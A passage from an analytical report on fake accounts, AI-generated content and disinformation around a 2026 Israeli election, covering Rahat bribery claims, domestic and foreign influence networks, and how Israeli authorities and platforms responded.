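| Second, 1 November | Ad Kan, a right-wing organisation | Fuel cards worth 400 shekels each | Joint List |
| Third, within a week of the vote | Channel 14 | 600 shekels | Ra'am or the Joint List |

Likud and Religious Zionism had sent about 2,000 observers to polling stations in Arab towns, and Channel 14 said its material came from them. Ad Kan introduced its witness as a member of the polling station's committee, but Zommer reports that he was a Likud observer. In Channel 14's account, an armed man had offered the bribe, while in Ad Kan's version he was one of fifty Bedouin confronting two Jews.

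Somebody may still have offered bribes in Rahat. Amit Halevi, a Likud lawmaker, said on Channel 14 that he had gone to the school at eight in the evening and met people who had received offers. Witnesses to real vote buying often disagree about the details, but rarely about which party made the offers. The video shows no offer, so it can't settle whether anyone made one.

Hostility to Arab citizens grew after the vote. Zommer cites a FakeReporter count of 9,069 mentions in anti-Arab discourse on X on 29 October, 428% more than on election day, which implies about 1,700 that day. In late November, Netanyahu was still promoting claims that the election had lacked integrity, according to the Palestine News Network's *نتنياهو يواصل حملة التشكيك بالانتخابات* (2026) ("Netanyahu continues his campaign to cast doubt on the election").

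Danny Citrinowicz predicted in July that Iranian operators would cast doubt on the results after the polls closed. Israeli politicians, a television channel and a campaigning organisation did so under their own names. If Iranian accounts joined in, they had plenty of Hebrew material to copy, and their influence would be very hard to separate from that of the Israelis who wrote it.

### The scale of hostile content before the vote

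The widest survey of the campaign is *Votes under Suspicion*, written by Afnan Kanaaneh for 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group also known as the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media. It covers Facebook, X and TikTok from 1 August to 27 October. 7amleh used an AI language model to help collect 30,808 posts in Hebrew, 12,037 in Arabic, and their comments. People reviewed part of the sample.

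7amleh classified 6.7% of the Hebrew content as incitement or racism against Palestinian citizens of Israel. Common themes were disloyalty, support for terrorism and an "internal enemy", and some posts called for expulsion or violence. Hostile rhetoric appeared in 43% of the Hebrew content about whether Arab parties should join a governing coalition. Many of the false stories about Arab voters therefore reached people who were already seeing Arab participation described as a danger.

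These percentages do not measure false content, because a racist insult may make no factual claim and a false story, such as one about ballot slips, may involve no racism. The 6.7% covers comments as well as posts, so it can't be applied to the 30,808 posts alone. The collection is also a sample, averaging about 350 Hebrew posts a day across three platforms, while FakeReporter counted thousands of anti-Arab mentions on X in a single day.

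The paper also discusses fake accounts, organised networks and AI-generated content about invented alliances and threats. It does not cover Telegram, where the cash-truck story appeared, and its coverage ends on election day, before the surge that FakeReporter measured.

### The Otzma Yehudit profiles

A month before the vote, FakeReporter exposed more than 100 fake accounts that promoted Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party led by Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister. *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) describes how they worked. The profiles had AI-generated pictures and posed as ordinary Israelis. When someone posted about Ben-Gvir or a rival candidate, many of them replied with the same one or two messages in different wordings. A reader would have thought that many people had independently reached the same opinion.

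FakeReporter suspected that AI was also operating the accounts, because their messages were so uniform. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the pictures, since a person with a list of talking points can also produce uniform messages.

Most of the accounts' targets were on the right. When Channel 14 carried reports critical of Ben-Gvir, the accounts said its staff were "like Netanyahu's mercenaries". When Bezalel Smotrich, who leads Religious Zionism, campaigned for more Jewish settlement in the Negev and Galilee, they replied that he "only remembered at election time". They also attacked Ofer Winter, the chairman of the smaller party Amcha Yisrael. Otzma Yehudit was competing with these politicians for some of the same voters, so it had an ordinary electoral reason to weaken them.

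Someone who knew only the content of the Otzma Yehudit network could easily have blamed Iran, because a foreign operator who wanted to split the right could have written almost every message. The accounts had false Israeli identities and generated faces, and they stirred up quarrels inside Netanyahu's bloc during a war. The fake accounts that urged Ben-Gvir to break up a joint list in 2022 had also tried to influence how the right organised itself.

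FakeReporter blamed the party because it found that all the accounts were connected to several genuine accounts of people directly involved in the campaign, and because it linked the network to the office of Ofer Rosenbaum, the campaign manager. The connections to campaign staff are suggestive but could mislead, since a foreign operator might make fake supporters follow real staff so that they look authentic. The link to Rosenbaum's office is much more important because, if sound, it identifies an operator or a client, which the generated faces and repeated messages could not do.

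This remains an allegation by FakeReporter, and Blizovsky's warning that coordination does not prove who ordered a network applies to domestic parties as much as to Iran. X has removed accounts after similar findings by the group. The Jerusalem Post's *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election* reported that Israeli police also had accounts removed shortly before the vote. Removing these accounts would not confirm the link to the campaign manager.

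An account that insults Netanyahu's supporters may belong to a rival on the right, so hostility to him isn't clear evidence that Iran or the opposition runs the account. Some of the tens of thousands of bots counted in Kan's investigation could have belonged to networks like the one in this case.

### The "Iranians" who campaigned for Netanyahu

Haaretz reported on 22 October that accounts which had promoted Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, were now promoting Netanyahu. The Palestine News Network's *حسابات مرتبطة بحملة ضد النظام الإيراني تروّج لنتنياهو* (2026) ("Accounts linked to a campaign against the Iranian regime promote Netanyahu") summarises the investigation in detail.

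Xpoz, the company whose collection tool INSS used to track Isnad, analysed about 1,600 accounts that had promoted Pahlavi in 2025. It found that 185 of them, roughly one in nine, had interacted with Netanyahu's accounts since the election period officially began on 27 July. The summary also gives a figure of 264 accounts that reposted his content. Reposting is a kind of interaction, so this larger figure may cover a wider group of accounts.

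Ten accounts promoted posts attacking Eisenkot. In one clip, Netanyahu claimed that Eisenkot would form a government with Yair Golan, Avigdor Liberman and the Arab parties. In another, he accused Eisenkot of opposing the killing of Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah. Some accounts wrote their own messages. One thanked "Bibi" (Netanyahu) and called him a king, and another posted an AI-generated picture with the slogan "Netanyahu 2026: strong leadership, strong Israel". An account with an Iranian identity called Lapid a traitor.

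Instagram accounts that had posted as Iranian supporters of Pahlavi began to comment in Hebrew under videos by Netanyahu and Likud. One wrote "Only Likud, only Bibi" under material from a right-wing Israeli influencer who recorded election clips in the studios of the company that produced Likud's campaign. Anyone can comment on a public video, so the comment does not show that the company ran the account.

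Haaretz also looked at an AI-generated Hebrew video that shows Netanyahu as a doctor treating three Israeli journalists for their "obsession" with him. It drew about 1.5 million views. Another analytics company found that around 5,000 accounts had interacted with the video and that only a third were from Israel. About a third of the rest, or roughly 1,100 accounts, appeared to belong to users from Iran.

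The 185 accounts are better described as suspicious than as proven fakes, because some of these users may be who they claim to be. Pahlavi visited Israel in 2023, and an Iranian who hates the Islamic Republic could sincerely admire the prime minister who went to war with it. Such a person would not need to know Hebrew, since X can translate posts. An interaction can also be hostile, and a list of accounts that promoted Pahlavi could include real supporters as well as fake ones.

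The case against the suspicious accounts depends on their history, which goes back to two networks that Haaretz and its sister publication TheMarker exposed in 2025. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, sources with direct knowledge of one project told the two publications that it had recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on X and Instagram, using AI tools to write messages and create content. The operation was based in Israel, and a private body that received government support paid for it. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* describes the campaign as supported and funded by Israel, which is a stronger claim because a government can finance an organisation without ordering everything it does.

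The second network matches one studied by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. One posted an AI-generated video of Israel's air strike on Tehran's Evin Prison at 12:05 local time on 23 June 2025, while the attack was still under way, and several international news outlets republished it as real. The accounts were created in 2023, but about 99.5% of their posts date from 2025. About half appeared to use the same obscure email domain, and the posting followed a regular working day in the Middle East. The researchers could not attribute the network conclusively. They considered an Israeli agency or a contractor working closely with one the most likely operator, gave the American government a medium-high likelihood,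 and thought another government unlikely. The timing of the video, which suggests advance knowledge of the strike, is much better evidence of who ran the network than the posting hours, which would fit Iran about as well as Israel.

The connection to Netanyahu's campaign comes from Haaretz. Citizen Lab's study came out a year before the election and does not mention support for the campaign. Even if the same operators still controlled the accounts in 2026, that would not show that Likud or the government had told them to campaign. A contractor might reuse old accounts for a new client, sell them, or support Netanyahu without instructions. It would be serious if public money had paid for accounts that later campaigned for the prime minister. In the week before the vote, FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute asked the Central Elections Committee to consider the suspicious accounts. The Palestine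 News Network's subheading mentions an Israeli denial, but its text does not say who issued it or what it covered.

After the vote, Haaretz published another report on the subject, about fake "Iranian" accounts on election day. Radio Farda and Press TV relayed it. A researcher who attributed every suspicious profile with Persian posts or Tehran in its biography to Iran could mistakenly include a network probably run from Israel.

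Press TV had a motive to publicise the story, because Pahlavi wants to replace the government that owns the channel. Its follow-up, *Fake accounts promoting Pahlavi, Netanyahu part of ‘coordinated political manipulation’* (2026), cited a researcher named Toossi, who argued that such operations had gone on for years, particularly since 2022. The investigations by Haaretz and Citizen Lab give that argument some support. They do not show that Pahlavi lacks real supporters, since an operator can create fake supporters for a politician who already has real ones.

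## How Israeli authorities and the platforms responded

Israel assigns responsibility for stopping fake accounts according to where their operators are, which investigators often don't learn until late in a case. The Shin Bet handles foreign operations, a police intelligence unit called Matzpen handles domestic ones, and the Central Elections Committee rules on complaints about campaign material. This made it unclear who should handle the "Iranian" accounts that praised Netanyahu. Going by their profiles, the Shin Bet was responsible, but the case belonged to the police if an Israeli contractor ran the accounts.

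Two other bodies had smaller roles. The Cyber Department of the State Attorney's Office, which heads the public prosecution, worked with the Shin Bet to remove accounts before the vote. The National Cyber Directorate defends civilian computer systems, so an attempt to hack an election website would concern it more directly than a fake profile. Naama Lazimi had alerted the directorate to her fan group, but this had produced no result by the time the case became public. The Shin Bet did not list the directorate among its partners in the removals.

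### The removals of 22 October

On 22 October, five days before the vote, the Shin Bet announced that it had worked with the Cyber Department and the Central Elections Committee to find and remove accounts used for foreign influence. According to Israel National News' *Shin Bet busts foreign interference campaign ahead of elections* (2026), the agency did not disclose how many accounts there were, which platforms they used, what they had posted, who ran them or from which country.

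Even the approximate number of accounts is uncertain. Israel National News wrote of "numerous" accounts, and the ultra-Orthodox news site Kikar HaShabbat used "many" in its headline. But the text of the Kikar HaShabbat article, which stays close to the Hebrew announcement, uses *mispar profilim*, "a number of profiles", which usually suggests a handful rather than hundreds. Rad translated it as "several".

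The legal route is also unclear. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Shin Bet deletes online accounts linked to election interference*, suggests that the agency deleted the accounts itself, but normally only the platform can do that. The three bodies may have obtained a court order, or they may have asked the platforms to enforce their own rules against fake accounts. The second seems more likely, because the Cyber Department has sent companies voluntary requests of this kind for years.

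The Shin Bet's announcement named no country, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that Iran ran fake accounts in this election. The agency may not have known who the operators were, or it may have wanted to hide how it had traced them. The accounts may also have come from several countries.

Politics doesn't explain the omission well. The day before, Netanyahu had told The Jerusalem Post that if Iran and its allies interfered, "we'll respond with force and might they can't even imagine". An official finding against Iran would have pressured him to carry out that threat, but it would also have helped a campaign that presented him as the leader Iran most wanted to see beaten.

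Activity described as foreign was not necessarily Iranian. In July, senior security officials told The Jerusalem Post that Turkey was trying to influence the election through social media, though they identified no accounts and did not say whether the Turkish government was directing the activity. A Russian network was also active on X in October.

Press coverage could still give the impression that the removed accounts were Iranian. The Jerusalem Post ended an article on the Shin Bet and police removals by describing a late-September investigation by Golden Owl, one of the companies INSS drew on. Golden Owl tied accounts posing as Israelis to Iran-linked actors. Some of these accounts claimed that the election results would be stolen, and others spread misinformation about how to vote. The article does not report that the Shin Bet removed them, though they would have been obvious accounts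 to remove.

### Matzpen and the domestic networks

Matzpen had been monitoring the internet for six months by the time of the vote. Police said domestic operators invented profiles, impersonated candidates, made up news about parties, circulated misleading AI-generated videos and flooded posts with comments to make a politician look popular or hated (Turgeman, 2026, *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears*). Eisenkot's party, Yashar, filed a complaint about a forged message in its name.

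According to Turgeman, the police announced on 25 October that Matzpen had got two networks on X and Facebook removed. The Jerusalem Post described a single network, on X, and reported that only some of its accounts were removed. Turgeman wrote a day later and may have had fuller information.

The police admitted that they can identify and disrupt only a small proportion of the people and networks involved. They said their immediate priority was to stop the activity, not to find and prosecute everyone behind it. That is sensible two days before a vote, because a takedown can be much faster than a prosecution. But it means the public may never learn who ran a network, and the operator can open new accounts. It also makes the label "domestic" less reliable, because the police can't be sure that all the operators were in Israel if they did not trace them.

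Police officials told Turgeman that the use of fake accounts would not decline much until the people responsible feared large fines or prison. Running such accounts can amount to impersonation or forgery under Israeli law. The threat of prosecution might deter campaign consultants in Israel, but operators in Iran have little reason to fear it.

Israeli companies are easier for the police to reach. In August, Boaz Balat, the head of the police investigations division, sent them what Ynet called an unusual letter. He warned technology firms against using bots, fake accounts and false information to create artificial displays of support, and said they could be legally liable if they ignored a real suspicion. The threat has some force even if the police never identify a firm's client, because a firm that rents out fake accounts has an office and a bank account.

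The police also had a problem of trust, because they answered to Itamar Ben-Gvir's ministry and, a month before the vote, FakeReporter had accused his party's campaign of running more than 100 fake accounts. Danny Levy, the police commissioner, promised to protect Israeli democracy "impartially and without compromise". The Jerusalem Post's report does not identify who ran the network that police exposed, so it is unclear whether the pro-Ben-Gvir accounts were part of it.

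### What election law can reach

Israel's main statute on campaign advertising dates from 1959, and the chairman of the Central Elections Committee can issue orders against material that violates it. A separate law on Knesset elections bans certain ways of influencing voters. Shwartz Altshuler, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, notes in *Israel’s first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test* that the banned methods include curses, boycotts and amulets. She argues that the country's election laws have never defined online election interference.

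Justice Noam Sohlberg tried to fill part of the gap with temporary regulations. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI*, an editorial from the end of July, sets out the main requirements. Campaigns must label material they have digitally created or substantially altered if people could mistake it for something authentic. The label must be prominent and stay on screen throughout the relevant footage, and audio needs a warning at the beginning and the end. Leaving out the label may break the law.

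According to the editorial, the test is whether the material could deceive people, whether or not a generative model made it. A party therefore can't avoid the rule by showing that it used ordinary photo editing, and the Committee doesn't have to prove that anyone used AI.

The rules depend on having someone to enforce them against. If a voter had complained about the "Daniel Omer" image, the Committee would have had to decide whether it was campaign material, then find the person who posted it, who had given a false name and was apparently abroad. In practice it could only have turned to X, which can remove a post without knowing who made it. The editorial concedes that labelling rules for Israeli parties will not stop foreign governments, anonymous networks or automated accounts. The rules might even help such accounts slightly, if voters come to assume that unlabelled videos are real.

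Politicians who post under their own names are easier to deal with. After the outcry over the AI-generated video of Eisenkot, Likud replaced the young man in it with a woman, though it denied that he was meant to resemble Eisenkot's dead son. The editorial does not credit the rules with that change. The polling-day picture from Sakhnin is a harder case because Netanyahu had shared a broadcaster's report, and it is unclear whether the duty to label covers sharing a report.

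The Committee also has to act fast. The editorial called for a quick and transparent process for complaints about synthetic media, and said a ruling would be "meaningless" if it came weeks after hundreds of thousands of voters had heard a fabricated recording. On polling day the Committee responded promptly to the claim about spoiled ballot slips, but it runs the polling stations and could check with its own staff. It has no such advantage with a rumour about a candidate, or with one of Shwartz Altshuler's examples, a WhatsApp voice message that seems to come from a friend and warns of violence at the polling station.

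### What the platforms did

The best figures on a platform's response during the campaign concern Doppelgänger, a Russian network. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a wave of its activity on X that targeted the Israeli, American and French elections. More than 50 fake personas posted between 7 and 9 October, and over 1,000 other accounts then pushed those posts into busy conversations by quoting them. Alethea estimated that this produced at least 150,000 quote-posts. About 38,000 were still visible by 10 October, as X had suspended the accounts behind the rest.

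X had removed about three-quarters of the quote-posts, or 112,000, within days. But the network was producing around 80 a minute, and with enough new accounts it could have replaced them in less than 24 hours. The suspensions also did not affect the copy of the Israeli news site Walla that many of the posts led to. Alethea warned that Google had already indexed the fabricated articles, and that chatbots, especially X's own Grok, might cite them in answers about the election.

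X was much slower with "Miriam Kozak", which it left up for months after the press had named the persona. This is probably because a single persona is harder to detect. Software can easily spot a thousand accounts created in bulk that post in bursts timed to the second, but a persona of the kind Iranian operators favour, which posts about the news and argues with people, looks much more like a real user.

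| Date | Who acted | What came down | Reported origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10 October | X | About 112,000 quote-posts from one network | Russia, according to Alethea |
| Mid-October | X, at FakeReporter's request | The "Miriam Kozak" account | Foreign, possibly Iranian |
| Announced 22 October | Shin Bet, with the Cyber Department and the Committee | "A number of" accounts on unnamed platforms | Foreign, no country named |
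| Announced 25 October | Police, with the State Attorney's Office | Two networks on X and Facebook | Israel, according to the police |

Kozak is the only case in the table with a reported link to Iran. It is unclear how many requests the Israeli authorities sent to Meta, X, TikTok and Telegram during the campaign, or how many the companies refused.

### The free-speech objection

When a security agency asks a company to remove an account, it can silence the user without going to a judge, and the user may never learn the state was involved. Two Israeli civil rights groups, Adalah and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, challenged the Cyber Department's voluntary requests on these grounds and argued that no law authorised such requests. The Supreme Court rejected their petition in 2021.

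The objection is stronger during an election, because the Shin Bet answers to the prime minister, who was a candidate. The agency published no list of the accounts it had removed, so outsiders can't tell whether any belonged to real Israelis. A wrongly suspended user could complain to the platform, but might not know to complain to the Shin Bet.

Keeping the details secret was justifiable for a few weeks, but not permanently. A foreign operator who pretends to be an Israeli voter has a weak claim to protection as a participant in Israeli debate, and publishing the details immediately could show the operator what gave the account away. The Committee's involvement is also some safeguard because a judge chairs it, although it is unclear whether Sohlberg reviewed individual accounts. If the Shin Bet published the account names now that the vote is over, researchers could check them against the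 Iranian networks they already know.

### The dispute over readiness

In a June report, the State Comptroller called Israel "completely unprepared" for foreign influence operations, Ifrah reported. The Comptroller found that, as of March 2026, Israel had neither a comprehensive national policy nor an authority to coordinate its response. In July, the Knesset's research centre warned that AI models make it easy to create thousands of fake accounts and tailor false news to each reader, Kahan reported under a headline describing Israel as unready for an election in the age of AI.

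David Siman-Tov partly blames Israel's outlook. He told Ifrah that the country had suffered a "conceptual failure" and needed to move from protecting infrastructure to "protecting the cognitive space", meaning what people believe. The National Cyber Directorate, for example, deals with attacks on civilian computers, but Lazimi had no obvious equivalent to contact about a campaign aimed at her supporters' opinions.

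The Shin Bet reportedly sent staff to countries with similar problems to study their methods. Levy said the police had made extensive preparations to secure the election. Several agencies also worked together on the removals without a national authority. These efforts do not fully address the Comptroller's criticism, which was about who is in charge.

The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media watchdog, argued on 31 August that experience abroad suggests the most dangerous moment for a democracy may come after the polls close. It called on Israel to prepare a plan for the following 72 hours and to demand accountability from social networks. It warned in its headline that a campaign claiming the election was stolen could break out as soon as the polls closed, which is roughly what happened.

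It is unclear whether any authority adopted such a plan. Matzpen's operation was due to end when voting closed at 10 p.m. on 27 October, just as the 72 hours would begin. The first version of the Rahat bribery story and the surge in anti-Arab posts on X came within those 72 hours. Israelis spread much of this material under their own names, so the plan would have needed prompt public rebuttals at least as much as takedowns.

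### After the vote, an argument about money

FakeReporter's study also came out during those 72 hours. It is unclear whether the Shin Bet, the Committee or any platform examined the Iran-linked infrastructure it reported. After the vote, the authorities' public argument about foreign interference mainly concerned money.

On 1 November, Sohlberg, standing beside Shin Bet head David Zini, said that the inquiry into suspected interference would not affect the results. Three days later the agency gave the Committee a much more alarming summary, describing foreign financing and influence that involved "enormous sums of money" and "thousands of people, possibly even more" (Ettinger 2026, *Shin Bet warns of vast foreign election funding but presents no evidence*). The Shin Bet named no foreign actors, declined to answer questions and said it still had to "connect the dots".

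The same day, Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara complained that the Shin Bet had kept its material from the joint investigation team for two days. By the next morning the agency had handed over some of it, Ynet reported. The police then concluded there was too little evidence to suspect security offences, while the Shin Bet insisted it had more to examine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet claims new evidence in election interference probe*. By 11 November the inquiry was focusing on possible party-financing offences. Sohlberg had meanwhile rejected Likud's request to delay the results.

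Iran's involvement is uncertain. On 1 November, Ynetnews' *Election bribery and foreign interference* (2026) reported that the suspicions concerned Qatar and Turkey. Ten days later, The Jerusalem Post cited reports by Walla that investigators had also looked at entities linked to Iran. The Shin Bet's word "influence" could cover fake accounts as well as money, but the agency did not describe any such accounts.

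Walla reported in November that the Shin Bet was treating the inquiry as a serious priority, thought it might take weeks, and planned to ask for more investigative tools.
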